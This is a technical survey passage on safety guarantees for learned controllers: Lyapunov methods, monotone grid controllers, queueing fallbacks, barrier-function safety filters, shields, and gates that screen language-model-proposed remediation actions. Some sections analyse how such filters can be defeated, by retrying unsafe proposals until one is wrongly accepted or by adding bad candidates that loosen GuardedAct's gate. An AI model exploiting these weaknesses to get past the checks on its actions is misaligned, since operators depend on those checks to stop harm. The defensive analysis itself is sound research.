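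In the shop example, the loop orders 80% of any shortfall or surplus, but each server has $\Delta$ times the expected effect, and $\Delta$ may depend on the size of the gap. The gap shrinks whenever $\Delta$ is between 0 and 2.5. Suppose the operators have measured $\Delta = 1.5$ at a gap of 20 units and know that $\Delta$ changes by at most 0.02 per unit. At a gap of 70, $\Delta$ could have reached 2.5, so the certified region is every gap below 70. If a trial at 60, which is inside the region, gives $\Delta = 1.6$, the region grows to 105, the smallest gap at which $\Delta$ could now reach 2.5. Changing the policy to order only 60% of the gap extends the region to 140, where $\Delta$ could have fallen to 0, meaning the servers have no effect.

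The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the data so far. The model gives a prediction for every state and action, along with a margin of error that is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere.
2. Using the worst case within that margin, find the policy and the largest level set of a Lyapunov function $V$ for which $V$ is sure to fall at every state in the set. The algorithm checks a grid of states and demands some extra decrease to cover the states between them.
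3. Among the actions whose next state is sure to stay in the set, pick the one with the most uncertain result. Drive the system to the state in question, try the action, and record what happens.

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the plant's response isn't random, that the algorithm can measure the whole state (with some noise), that $V$ and a locally stable policy are available from the start, and that there is a known limit on how sharply the model's errors can vary from state to state. Under these assumptions, they prove that, with a chosen probability such as 99%, the estimated region always lies inside the true region of attraction and no experiment takes the plant outside it. They also prove that the algorithm eventually explores nearly everything it could have explored safely.

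Finding the best policy in step 2 is intractable, so Berkenkamp and colleagues improved the policy by gradient descent and then computed the region for the result. They tested this version on a simulated pendulum whose initial model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, a neural-network controller had a much larger certified region, and the pendulum never fell over. But the theoretical margins of error were so wide that learning would have been slow, so they used a margin of two standard deviations instead. This makes the decrease in $V$ very likely at each state separately, but not at every state at once. If a grid had 1,000 independent points, intervals with 95% coverage would miss the true value at about 50 of them. Errors at neighboring states are closely related, so the problem is less serious than this example suggests, but the 99% guarantee doesn't cover the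 pendulum run.

Newer verifiers, such as the one by Wei and colleagues, can check larger systems than a uniform grid can, but they require a bound on the model's error. The statistical model here supplies that bound only by assuming that the error varies smoothly. The retry queue fits that assumption poorly, because its behavior changes within a few dozen requests. A limit on how fast the error can vary that was loose enough to allow for this would let the certified region grow only in tiny steps.

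"Safe" in this method also means only that the loop can recover. To measure the loop at a shortfall of 60 units, the shop must either wait for a surge or take servers from paying customers. A team that considers such a shortfall unacceptable would have to exclude it from the region, and would then learn nothing about how the loop behaves there.

### Controllers that are stable for any weights

On power grids, certain restrictions on the form of a neural controller make the loop stable whatever the controller's weights are. Training can then optimize for performance alone, without a statistical model or a verifier.

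Voltage control is the simpler case. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which can raise or lower the local voltage by changing their *reactive power* (power that flows back and forth without doing net work). Let $e_i$ be the voltage error at connection point $i$. At each step, the inverter there lowers its reactive power by $u_i(e_i)$, using only its own measurement. In the usual linear model of a local network,

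$$e(k+1) = e(k) - X\,u\big(e(k)\big),$$

where the matrix $X$ describes how reactive power at each point affects the voltage at every other. $X$ is symmetric and positive definite. Let $\Lambda$ be its largest eigenvalue, which is the most that $X$ can stretch any vector. Write $u_i = s_i e_i$, so that $s_i$ is the fraction of the error to which inverter $i$ responds. This fraction may vary with the error in any way. With $V = e^\top X^{-1} e$, one step gives

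$$V(k+1) - V(k) = -2\,e^\top u + u^\top X u \;\le\; -\sum_i s_i\,(2 - \Lambda s_i)\,e_i^2.$$

This is negative whenever every $s_i$ lies between 0 and $2/\Lambda$. With one inverter and $\Lambda = 1$, it reduces to $-g(2-g)x^2$, as for the shop's shortfall. A network satisfies the condition if its output is zero at zero error and its slope stays between these limits.

*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) replaces the uniform limit of $2/\Lambda$ with a separate one for each inverter, which allows a wider range of controllers during training. In simulation, this reduced the average cost by about 5% compared with the uniform limit and about 18% compared with the best linear controller. Training without a stability constraint sometimes produced unstable controllers. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*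 (2025) relaxes the condition for inverters that can exchange measurements. Their responses need to be monotone only as a group, so one inverter can react to a voltage problem at another.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, prove a similar result for frequency. When a grid loses generation, its frequency drops, and inverters can help by supplying more power. Consider one generator connected to a large grid. Let $\omega$ be its frequency deviation and $\delta$ its angle relative to the grid. Then

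$$\dot\delta = \omega, \qquad M\dot\omega = p - D\omega - u(\omega) - B\sin\delta,$$

where $M$ is the generator's inertia, $p$ the net power supplied to it, $D > 0$ its natural damping, $B$ the strength of the line, and $u(\omega)$ the controller's response. At equilibrium, $\omega = 0$ and $B\sin\delta^* = p$. Take the energy relative to that point:

$$E = \tfrac12 M\omega^2 + B(\cos\delta^* - \cos\delta) - p\,(\delta - \delta^*), \qquad \dot E = -D\omega^2 - \omega\,u(\omega).$$

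If $u$ always has the same sign as $\omega$, the energy falls whenever the generator is off its normal frequency. In a network of many generators, the frequency may settle at a common value $\omega^*$ other than zero. The last term then becomes $(\omega - \omega^*)\big(u(\omega) - u(\omega^*)\big)$ for each generator. This product is never negative if $u$ is an increasing function, which is why Cui and colleagues require monotone controllers. They add a small extra term to the energy so that it also falls when $\omega = \omega^*$ but the angles have not reached their equilibrium values.

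Each controller consists of ReLU units constrained so that no segment has a negative slope, for example by storing each slope as the square of an unconstrained number. The proof doesn't use the values of $M$, $D$ or $B$, so it still holds if those values are wrong or the power network's layout changes. Neither a certificate for one fitted model nor a trained policy's test record gives this assurance. The proof also holds when the inverters' power is limited, because a response that levels off is still not decreasing. In simulation, these controllers outperformed the best linear ones, while unconstrained training again sometimes produced unstable controllers. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) extends the same restriction to controllers that respond to an accumulated error instead of the current one.

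The theorem assumes that lines lose no power, that voltages stay constant and that inverters respond instantly. It therefore allows arbitrarily steep responses, including ones that would be unsafe on a real inverter with a measurement delay. Cui and colleagues simulated a more detailed generator model with measurement dynamics, but the proof does not cover that model. Their stated region of attraction also seems too large, because it includes every state in which connected generators differ by less than 90 degrees in angle, whatever their frequencies. A generator that is turning fast enough can swing past 90 degrees, where the proof no longer applies, before its energy has fallen much. The proof does support any level set of the energy function that fits inside the 90-degree limit.

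The same idea works for the shop's autoscaler. Without delay, the safe range for $g$ is 0 to 2, so a designer can have a network set $g$ between 0.1 and 1.9 and multiply the shortfall by it. The loop is then stable for any weights and any inputs, such as the time of day. For delays of up to two steps, Berezansky and Braverman's theorem covers any network that always orders between 5% and 14% of the measured shortfall. At a constant 14%, the shortfall eventually shrinks by about a quarter per step, and at 5% by about 6%.

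Such a loop also adds no capacity until there is a shortfall, so it can't prepare for surges, and preparing for them is the main reason to use a learned autoscaler. Measuring the shortfall against forecast demand would fix that, but the loop would then converge to the forecast even if the forecast is wrong. The approach also has no obvious equivalent for restarts and rollbacks, which have no size to adjust.

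### Queues with a known rule outside a boundary

Simple rules such as "serve the longest queue that can be served" keep many queueing networks stable without knowledge of arrival rates, but they don't generally minimize waiting. *RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) restricts the learned policy to times when queues are short and switches to a known stabilizing rule when they are long.

The Foster–Lyapunov argument applies here for every learned policy, however bad, because outside a finite region the known rule makes some function $\Phi$ of the queue lengths fall by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average. The system therefore returns to the region within about $\Phi/\varepsilon$ steps. Queue lengths can change by only a limited amount per step, so the system can't move far outside the region in one step.

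Suppose the shop switches on all its servers whenever more than 200 requests are waiting. Together the servers handle 12 requests per second, and 9.5 arrive, so a queue of 250 shrinks to 200 in 20 seconds on average. But if the learned policy switches servers off when the queue is shorter, the queue climbs back to 200 and stays near there indefinitely. The system is stable in the queueing sense, but customers wait about 20 seconds each. The boundary therefore has to be set at a queue length the shop can accept.

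Liu and colleagues prove more about policies once learning has finished. Their algorithm estimates the network's transition probabilities from episodes of random actions, which it runs less often over time, and calculates the best policy for a version of the network whose queues can hold at most $U$ requests. They assume that this policy also has a drift toward shorter queues. The chance of the real queues exceeding $U$ then shrinks exponentially as $U$ grows, while the queue length accumulated during each excursion above $U$ grows only as a power of $U$. The average queue length therefore gets arbitrarily close to the true optimum if $U$ is large enough. In simulated problems of server allocation, routing and switching, the algorithm produced clearly shorter queues than the known rules.

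Increasing $U$ enlarges the state space, which has $(U+1)^D$ states for $D$ queues. Four queues with $U = 50$ have 6.8 million states. A larger $U$ also lets the random actions in early episodes build up longer queues of real requests.

The guarantee depends most on the known rule. If waiting clients resend their requests, switching on every server may not be enough, and the rule may have to reject most new requests, as it would for the retry queue. The state must also include the clients waiting to retry, or the boundary will be in the wrong place. Splitting control this way is appealing for remediation because the proof needs no information about the network that controls short queues. Filters that check each action at run time apply the same principle more selectively.

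### Stability terms in the reward

Many systems are trained with a reward for stable behavior, which is easier than enforcing it. Training then tends to produce stable behavior, but the policy may still give up stability for some other reward. Cui and colleagues reject penalties for unstable behavior because training uses a limited number of samples, whereas stability has to hold over a whole set of states. *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) takes an intermediate approach, training a Lyapunov function alongside the controller and penalizing violations of the Lyapunov condition. On a standard test grid with 39 connection points, training without the penalty could produce an unstable controller. Each simulated run lasted two seconds (100 steps of 20 milliseconds), which is short for judging whether a grid settles.

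Younesi, Najafabadi Samani and colleagues (2025), in *Splitwise*, go further and state a theorem. Their system divides the work of running a language model between a small device, such as a phone, and a cloud server. A reinforcement-learning policy decides which parts run where as the network's speed changes. If $Q$ requests are waiting, $A$ arrive and the system can complete $\mu$ in a step, then $\tfrac12 Q^2$ changes on average by at most

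$$\text{constant} + Q\,\big(\mathbb{E}[A] - \mu\big).$$

At each step, the drift-plus-penalty method from queueing theory chooses the action that minimizes $Q(\mathbb{E}[A] - \mu)$ plus $W$ times the action's penalty, where $Q$ is the queue length, $A$ is the number of arriving requests, $\mu$ is the number the action completes, and $W$ is a weight. Suppose some available action always completes $\epsilon$ more requests than arrive. The chosen action scores at least as well as that one, so when the queue is long enough it must also reduce $Q$ on average. This puts an upper limit on the average queue length.

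*Splitwise* adds the drift to the reward and claims the same limit for the trained policy. The proof sketch relies on the claim that the policy "learns to take actions that minimize drift when queues grow large", which itself needs proof. A trained network only approximates the minimizing choice, and one bad choice at a particular queue length could trap the queue there. The theorem therefore covers an ideal policy but not the trained one.

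The formulas, as printed, also work against their stated purpose. *Splitwise* applies its weight to the drift instead of the cost, and lowers that weight as the queue grows. With the published settings, the weight falls from 10 for an empty queue to about 0.17 at 50 waiting requests, the level that Younesi and colleagues call critical. Since the drift also contains a factor of $Q$, the pressure to shorten the queue is about four times weaker at 50 requests than at 10. Lowering the weight would make sense if it applied to the cost, so this may be a notation error.

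The system still performed better with the drift term. The full system was stable at 8.5 requests per second, with a response time of 87 milliseconds. Without the term, the response time was 91 milliseconds, but the system was unstable at only 6 requests per second. This difference in stability would hardly have been visible from response time alone. These results apply only to particular request rates. A guarantee would require checking that, in every state with a long queue, the trained policy completes requests faster than they arrive.

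"Stability" sometimes refers to the learning process. Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026), in *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments*, train an autoscaler with two neural networks, one to choose actions and one to evaluate them. This makes learning more stable by reducing overestimates of an action's value, but it does not establish whether the closed loop settles. Their reward includes processor use and a penalty for slow responses, with no term for oscillation.

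A hand-written rule deals with oscillation instead. At each step, the rule closes 60% of the gap between the current number of servers and the number that the forecast workload requires, which is the shop's original loop with $g = 0.6$. In simulation, the learned policy alone changed the number of servers 3,785 times, more often than a simple threshold rule. With the smoothing rule it made 2,488 changes, and the share of slow responses fell from 17.7% to 11.8%. So the improvement in stability came from the hand-written rule. The evidence is limited, because the simulation leaves out the time that servers take to start, and the results for the threshold rule differ between two of the comparisons (3,139 and 2,974 changes). Kumar and colleagues offer no theorem about the policy or the smoothing rule.

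*Learning to Remember* does penalize changes in the number of servers, with a weight of 0.08 against 0.55 for response time. Adding ten servers at once costs 0.4 points, while going from very slow to fast responses gains 1.1. The policy will therefore make large changes whenever they prevent slow responses, which seems sensible but puts no bound on oscillation. Its designers ran it on two real Kubernetes clusters, using recorded traffic, and counted how many servers each autoscaler added or removed over 1,000 one-minute steps:

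| Autoscaler | Average servers | Servers added or removed | Steps with average response within 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler learned policy | 1.3 | 52 | 49.6% |
| Kubernetes, fixed 50% target | 1.5 | 97 | 43.5% |
| Full learned policy | 11.7 | 929 | 98.8% |
| KEDA, which scales on request rate | 47–48 | 2,230–2,325 | 100% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the learned policies could admit up to three times the recorded traffic and the Kubernetes autoscaler could not. The two steadiest autoscalers gave the worst service because they kept too few servers and rarely changed the number. A reward for steadiness alone would have favored them. *Learning to Remember* therefore warns that the amount of scaling activity does not reliably indicate stability.

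In most steps, the full policy chose the same utilization target, 30%, and let Kubernetes' ordinary formula add and remove servers. A team that wanted a proof could fix the target at 30% and analyze the resulting loop, which contains no neural network.

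## Filtering a learned controller's actions at run time

A team can also leave a trained policy as it is and put a separate program, a *safety filter*, between the policy and the plant. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that could move the system out of a chosen set of safe states. Only the filter needs a proof, and the filter can be much simpler than the policy.

### The barrier condition

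Suppose the shop now has 20 servers that each handle 100 requests per second, and 1,500 requests arrive per second. Its spare capacity $h$ is 2,000 − 1,500 = 500, and the state counts as safe while $h \ge 0$. An agent finds six servers responding slowly and proposes to restart all six at once. That would remove 600 requests per second of capacity and lower $h$ to −100, overloading the shop.

A *control barrier function* is a function $h$ that is non-negative exactly on the safe set and for which every safe state has at least one available action $u$ with

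$$h\big(F(x,u)\big) \;\ge\; \kappa\,h(x), \qquad 0 \le \kappa < 1.$$

(This $h$ is unrelated to the harm $h(x)$ in the training constraint.) With $\kappa = 0.6$, spare capacity at each step must be at least 60% of its value at the previous step. From 500 it may fall to 300, so the filter lets the agent restart two servers. If a restart takes one step, those two are back by the next check, and the filter allows three more restarts. It allows the last one at the following check. The agent restarts all six servers while spare capacity goes from 500 to 300, 200, 400 and back to 500.

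If every executed action satisfies the condition, then $h(x(k)) \ge \kappa^k h(x(0))$ (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025, *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*). This bound is never negative, so the safe set is forward invariant. A larger $\kappa$ slows the approach to the boundary. With $\kappa = 0$, the filter would allow five restarts at once and leave no spare capacity. Some early barrier conditions did not let $h$ fall at all. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) criticizes this as too restrictive away from the boundary. In the shop, such a condition would forbid every restart unless new servers arrived at the same time.

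For plants described by differential equations, the condition limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. At the boundary, $h$ is zero and may not fall any further. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, show that the two conditions correspond exactly once the time step is fixed. For example, keeping 60% every 15 seconds corresponds to $\alpha(h) = 0.034\,h$, with time in seconds. The discrete condition by itself covers only the moments of the checks, so $h$ could dip below zero and recover between them.

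The usual filter looks for the allowed action closest to the proposed one:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - \pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\big(F(x,u)\big) \ge \kappa\,h(x).$$

Here $u$ is the number of restarts, so the solution is the largest allowed number up to six. For many continuous-time plants the constraint is linear in $u$, and a computer can solve the problem in real time. The discrete version is generally harder.

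### Why the source of the action doesn't matter

The policy $\pi$ appears in the objective of this problem but not in its constraint, and the proof uses only the constraint. If a team retrained the policy, replaced it with a language model or lost control of it to an attacker, performance might suffer, but $h$ would still never go below zero.

This argument assumes that the filter makes no mistakes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) examine filters that do make mistakes in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. Suppose a filter tests each proposal separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. If the controller keeps submitting different unsafe proposals until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40% within ten tries and 92% within fifty. This can happen without a malicious controller, because many agents try again after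 a rejection.

They fix this by having the filter compute the whole set of allowed actions before it reads the proposal, and by bounding the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. They prove that this probability equals the risk from the worst possible controller. The result also requires that the controller has no other route to the plant and that nothing it supplies affects the allowed set. Over many steps, if the fallback for rejected proposals is safe, the total risk is at most the sum of the risks per step plus any risk remaining in the safety proof. A loop that runs every 15 seconds makes 5,760 decisions a day, so keeping the sum of the risks per step to 1% a day requires a risk below two in a million per decision.

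The shop's filter easily meets the first requirement. It computes the set {0, 1, 2} from measured capacity and load, so the set can be wrong only if a measurement or the model is wrong.

Wan and colleagues also prove that when two situations produce identical measurements, no filter can permit an action more often in one than in the other. Suppose a database has stopped answering. Restarting it is the right repair if it has crashed, but will corrupt data if it is in the middle of a long write. If the measurements are the same in both cases, a filter that permits the harmful restart at most 1% of the time can permit the useful one at most 1% of the time too. More readings from the same sensors don't help, so the operators need a measurement that differs between the two cases.

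### Disturbances, old readings and slow actions

Suppose the filter allows two restarts, and load jumps by 400 requests per second before the next check. $h$ is then −100 instead of 300. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes constant load.

A margin fixes this if the disturbance has a known limit. As with model error and Lyapunov functions, if the real next state differs from the predicted one, $\hat x$, by at most $w$, and $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $h$ ends up at most $Lw$ below its predicted value. It is therefore enough to require

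$$h(\hat x) \;\ge\; \kappa\,h(x) + Lw.$$

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) proves that this condition keeps the safe set invariant, provided every safe state has an action that satisfies it. In the shop, $L = 1$ and $w = 400$, so the predicted spare capacity must be at least 0.6 × 500 + 400 = 700. Even with no restarts it would be only 500, so the filter has to add two servers. The filter would allow two restarts at once only if spare capacity were already 1,500, which takes 30 servers.

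With $\kappa = 0$ the requirement drops to 400, and the filter allows one restart. If the worst jump then happens, $h$ falls to zero, and by the next check the shop must bring the restarted server back and add three more. If load could keep rising by 400 at every check, any finite number of servers would eventually be too few, so no barrier function would exist. Bounding the load is often more practical. If load never exceeds 1,900 requests per second, 19 working servers are always enough, and one of the 20 can be offline at any time.

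Without a margin, the original rule still keeps $h$ from falling below −1,000, as long as the loop can keep finding actions that satisfy the rule when $h$ is negative. This is because each step gives $h(x(k+1)) \ge 0.6\,h(x(k)) - 400$, which puts the lower bound at −400/0.4 = −1,000. For the shop, a shortage of 1,000 would be a serious outage. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general results of this kind, the barrier counterpart of input-to-state stability.

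Random traffic may have no useful upper limit. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) apply the barrier condition to a probability instead. Their filter keeps the expected probability of staying safe over a fixed future period above a chosen level. They tested it on simulated cars on slippery roads. This kind of guarantee covers one period at a time, so a 99% chance of staying safe for the next hour, renewed every hour, still allows about one failure every hundred hours.

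The filter must also reserve more spare capacity when its measurements are old. Suppose load can rise by at most 10 requests per second every second, and the filter only has to keep $h$ non-negative at the next check, 15 seconds away. If a fresh reading is 1,500 requests per second, load will be at most 1,650 by then, so three servers can restart. If the reading is already 30 seconds old, load could reach 1,950, and no server can restart. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) similarly adds a margin that grows with the possible gap between the last estimate and the true state.

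A filter that otherwise works can fail when actions take effect late. Suppose a filter is meant to keep six servers from all going offline at once. A restart command takes two extra checks to show up in the measurements, and the server then stays offline for several steps. The measurements show 500 units of spare capacity at three checks in a row, so the filter allows two restarts each time, and all six servers go offline together.

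*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) has the filter check the state the plant will reach once all earlier commands have taken effect, much as an autoscaler can subtract the capacity already on order. The shop's filter would predict 300 after the first two restarts and allow one more, then predict 200 and allow none. Kiss and colleagues treat prediction errors as a disturbance and add a margin for them. Paredes Salazar and colleagues handle an unknown delay in linear systems by checking further ahead, assuming the same action continues throughout. In a simulation with a one-step delay and $\kappa = 0.6$, the system stayed within its limits when the filter checked more than one step ahead.

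### When no safe action exists

*Key Considerations for Auto-Scaling* (2025) reports that one service of a benchmark shop took nearly five minutes to start in tests with default Kubernetes settings. Suppose the shop's new servers are equally slow and load rises by 2 requests per second every second, or about 600 requests per second over five minutes. If the shop has spare capacity for 500 requests per second now, it will be about 100 short by the time the first new server is ready, whatever the loop does. Spare capacity $h$ is then not a valid barrier function, because in some states with $h \ge 0$ no action can keep $h$ from later falling below zero.

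The true safe set follows from a second function,

$$M(x) = \min\Big\{h(x),\; \max_u M\big(F(x,u)\big)\Big\},$$

which is the lowest value $h$ will ever take if the controller makes the best possible choice at every step from now on. In the example it is at most −100. The states with $M(x) \ge 0$ form the largest set that any controller can keep safe. Wang, Cohen and colleagues computed such a set for a simulated car on a race track, a system with five variables. The set shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed increases, because a faster car needs more room to turn or stop. Rising load reduces the shop's safe set in the same way. The standard method evaluates $M$ on a grid, so its cost grows exponentially with the number of variables.

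Adding an action can be easier than computing the set. If the shop can reject requests immediately, every state has a safe action, but the guarantee then covers only the requests the shop accepts.

Limits on the actions can cause the same problem. Kiss and colleagues show that a limit on the state and a limit on the input may each be satisfiable while no action satisfies both. For example, the margin for a load jump might require two more servers when a spending rule allows adding only one per check. The optimization then has no solution, so the designers must decide beforehand which limit to relax.

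### Safe but never repaired

If load is constant, a filter that allows only "do nothing" keeps the shop's spare capacity at 500 but prevents every repair.

Less obvious versions can occur with sensible rules. Suppose six of the 20 servers show out-of-date prices, only a restart fixes them, and load is steady at 1,900. Spare capacity is 100 and must stay at or above 60. Restarting one server would reduce it to zero, so the filter blocks the restart now and at every later check. Customers will keep seeing the wrong prices even if the agent proposes the right repair every 15 seconds. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the filter blocks all restarts whenever spare capacity is below 250.

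Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, studied this problem for continuous systems. They started with controllers that bring the system back to its target from anywhere and found that adding a filter can leave the system stuck at another state, cycling forever, or drifting without limit. The stuck states lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the filter's correction exactly cancels the controller's push toward the target. Some of them attract nearby states, so a small disturbance doesn't free the system. Changing $h$ or $\alpha$ without changing the safe set doesn't remove them. In one example, a stuck state of this kind exists for every controller that would otherwise stabilize the system. (The shop's deadlock has a different cause, namely that restarts come in whole units, and $\kappa = 0$ would remove it.)

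*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives tests for whether a filtered loop has extra equilibria or unbounded runs when the plant is linear and has one linear limit. The loop switches between two sets of linear equations, one with the filter active and one without, and the tests use the eigenvalues of the first set. The paper also gives a method for designing a linear controller that remains stable once filtered. The tests don't cover neural networks, so a team with a trained policy would have to check the filtered loop separately.

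### Requiring recovery as well

The direct way to get both properties is to put a Lyapunov condition into the same optimization:

$$\min_{u,\,s \ge 0}\; \|u - \pi(x)\|^2 + p\,s^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} h\big(F(x,u)\big) \ge \kappa\,h(x), \\ V\big(F(x,u)\big) \le (1-a)\,V(x) + s. \end{cases}$$

The barrier condition is strict, but the slack $s$ lets $V$ fall more slowly than planned, or even rise, with a penalty set by $p$. Without $s$, the problem may have no solution. For example, if $V$ is the number of servers with wrong prices, reducing it may require a restart that the barrier condition forbids. The slack then allows a solution without a restart, and the wrong prices remain. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that the same effect can occur in continuous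 systems, even in a linear system with a single convex region to avoid.

A better $V$ resolves the shop's conflict. The loop first has to create spare capacity, so $V$ should fall when it does. Let

$$V = 2 \times (\text{servers with wrong prices}) + (\text{servers still needed to bring } h \text{ up to } 300).$$

At the start, $V = 12 + 2 = 14$. Suppose adding a server and restarting one each take one step. The loop first adds two servers, one at a time, which brings $V$ to 12 and $h$ to 300. It then restarts one server per step. The first restart lowers $V$ to 11, the next five lower it to 1, and it reaches 0 when the last server returns. $V$ falls at each of the nine steps, and $h$ never drops below its starting value of 100. The repair takes two and a quarter minutes and satisfies both conditions without any slack.

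*On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) calls a Lyapunov function "CLF-compatible" if the combined optimization has no stable equilibrium other than the target. Finding one for a real system takes some insight into how the repair should proceed, as the shop example suggests. The repair also needs resources, so if the shop could not add servers, no choice of $V$ would help.

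### Switching to a fallback controller

The *Simplex architecture* replaces the learned controller instead of adjusting its actions. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, a monitor switches from a high-performance but unverified controller to a simple, verified one when the system gets close to an unsafe region.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. Suppose the shop's fallback is proven to recover from any queue of up to 500 requests, and the queue can grow by at most 120 between checks. The learned controller may keep control only while the queue is at most 380. If switching takes effect one check late, the limit is 260. In general, the worst possible next state must lie inside the fallback's region of attraction. With a Lyapunov function $V$, the monitor can check this by testing whether $V$ will stay below a fixed level. Nobody has to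 analyze the learned controller, so the methods for verifying small neural controllers need only be applied to the fallback, which is even simpler.

RL-QN's stabilizing rule for long queues is this kind of fallback. In cloud operations, the usual fallback is to stop acting and call an engineer, which is safe only if the system doesn't deteriorate in the meantime. The retry queue, for example, would need a fallback that throttles traffic.

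The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the learned controller. If it hands control back as soon as the queue falls below the limit, the learned controller may push the queue straight back up. Wang, Cohen and colleagues warn of this rapid switching, or *chattering*, and say that barrier filters make smoother corrections. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a problem with barrier filters, along with the computation needed to solve an optimization at every step. For a loop that runs every 15 seconds, the computation hardly matters, and a dwell time, or minimum time between switches, limits the switching.

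### Shields for discrete actions

A filter that picks the closest allowed action works when the action is setting the number of servers, but a restart and a rollback have no natural distance between them. For discrete actions like these, a *shield* uses a precomputed list of the actions allowed in each state.

Consider a database with two copies, at least one of which must always be running. An upgrade first copies files, which is harmless, and then restarts copy A. Once started, it can't be stopped. If copy B has failed and can't be repaired in time, starting the upgrade leads to an outage one step later. An algorithm finds such traps by working backward:

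1. Start with every state in which at least one copy is running.
2. Remove each state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set. This removes "upgrade in progress, B failed", even though A is still running.
3. Repeat until no more states disappear.

The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the final set, so it blocks the agent from starting the upgrade while B is down. The final set is the discrete version of the states with $M(x) \ge 0$. Some shields instead limit the probability of reaching a bad state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a tool called TEMPEST for this kind of shield. According to the paper, realistic systems usually need a simplified model that preserves the safety guarantee, and building one takes considerable expertise.

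*A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (2026) tested a shield on a simulated cloud of graphics processors. The shield blocks actions that would make the backlog grow rapidly. Over 8,000 training episodes, it greatly reduced the number of runs that crashed from excessive backlog, and unsafe steps fell to zero in the evaluation runs. The zero result mainly confirms that the shield works as designed, since it blocks the actions defined as unsafe in the model. In a harder test with a sudden burst of demand, the unshielded policy failed to recover safely.

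### GuardedAct

Gates for software repair also check an agent's actions before they reach the live system, but many use risk estimates instead of a proof. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes one such gate and states that the gate's assurance "remains probabilistic and calibration-dependent".

GuardedAct, presented by Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tries out each repair in a sandbox first. A language model proposes a ranked list of repairs. The sandbox, a small replica built from stand-ins for the real services, replays the last five minutes of measurements and simulates the next 60 seconds after each repair. The repair's *blast radius* $B$ is the total share of that time for which nearby services get much slower or return many more errors, weighted by their traffic. GuardedAct combines it with a fixed score $r$ for how easily an action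 of that type can be undone:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\max}}\,(1 - r).$$

If the confidence is at least 0.6, the repair runs automatically. Otherwise it goes to a person. $B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the candidate repairs for the same incident, so the result depends on how a repair compares with the alternatives:

| Repair | Reversibility, $r$ | Runs automatically if $B$ is at most |
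|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | any value |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Draining a server | 0.20 | 50% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of $B_{\max}$ |

GuardedAct's gate always passes a configuration rollback, however much damage the rollback does in the sandbox. If a restart with a blast radius of 0.4 is the only candidate, it scores 0.1 and is sent to a person. If the language model also proposes something with a blast radius of 1, the same restart scores 0.64 and runs automatically. A bad suggestion makes the gate more permissive, which violates Wan and colleagues' requirement that nothing supplied by the controller affect the allowed set. GuardedAct also labels repairs as low, medium or high risk by comparing them with 50 past incidents. Requiring a "low" label as well would largely fix the problem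 with bad suggestions, but the published decision rule doesn't use the labels.

Cai and colleagues injected each of five kinds of fault 100 times into a benchmark social network running in 30 Kubernetes pods. GuardedAct restored service within five minutes in 87.4% of trials, and its repairs degraded 5.2% of previously unaffected services. When the same language model chose from the same types of repair without the sandbox and gate, the figures were 78% and 14.2%. With no restriction on the type of repair, they were 64% and 25.6%.

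This is a large improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sandbox, because GuardedAct also sent 35% of its actions to people and the alternatives sent none. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 raised the recovery rate to 94%, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing the gate altogether reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points.

### Risk-constrained intervention

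*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* combines a limit during training with a check on each action at run time. Training uses a constrained Markov decision process in which at most 10% of decisions should be false repairs, which fail or make matters worse. At run time, a gate gives each action three scores: how far its effects could spread, how likely a rollback is to fail (irreversibility), and how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome. The gate rejects an action that exceeds the limit on any one score. In one incident, it rejected a restart of a payment service because the irreversibility score was 0.59 and the limit was 0.55. The system drained the service's connections instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds.

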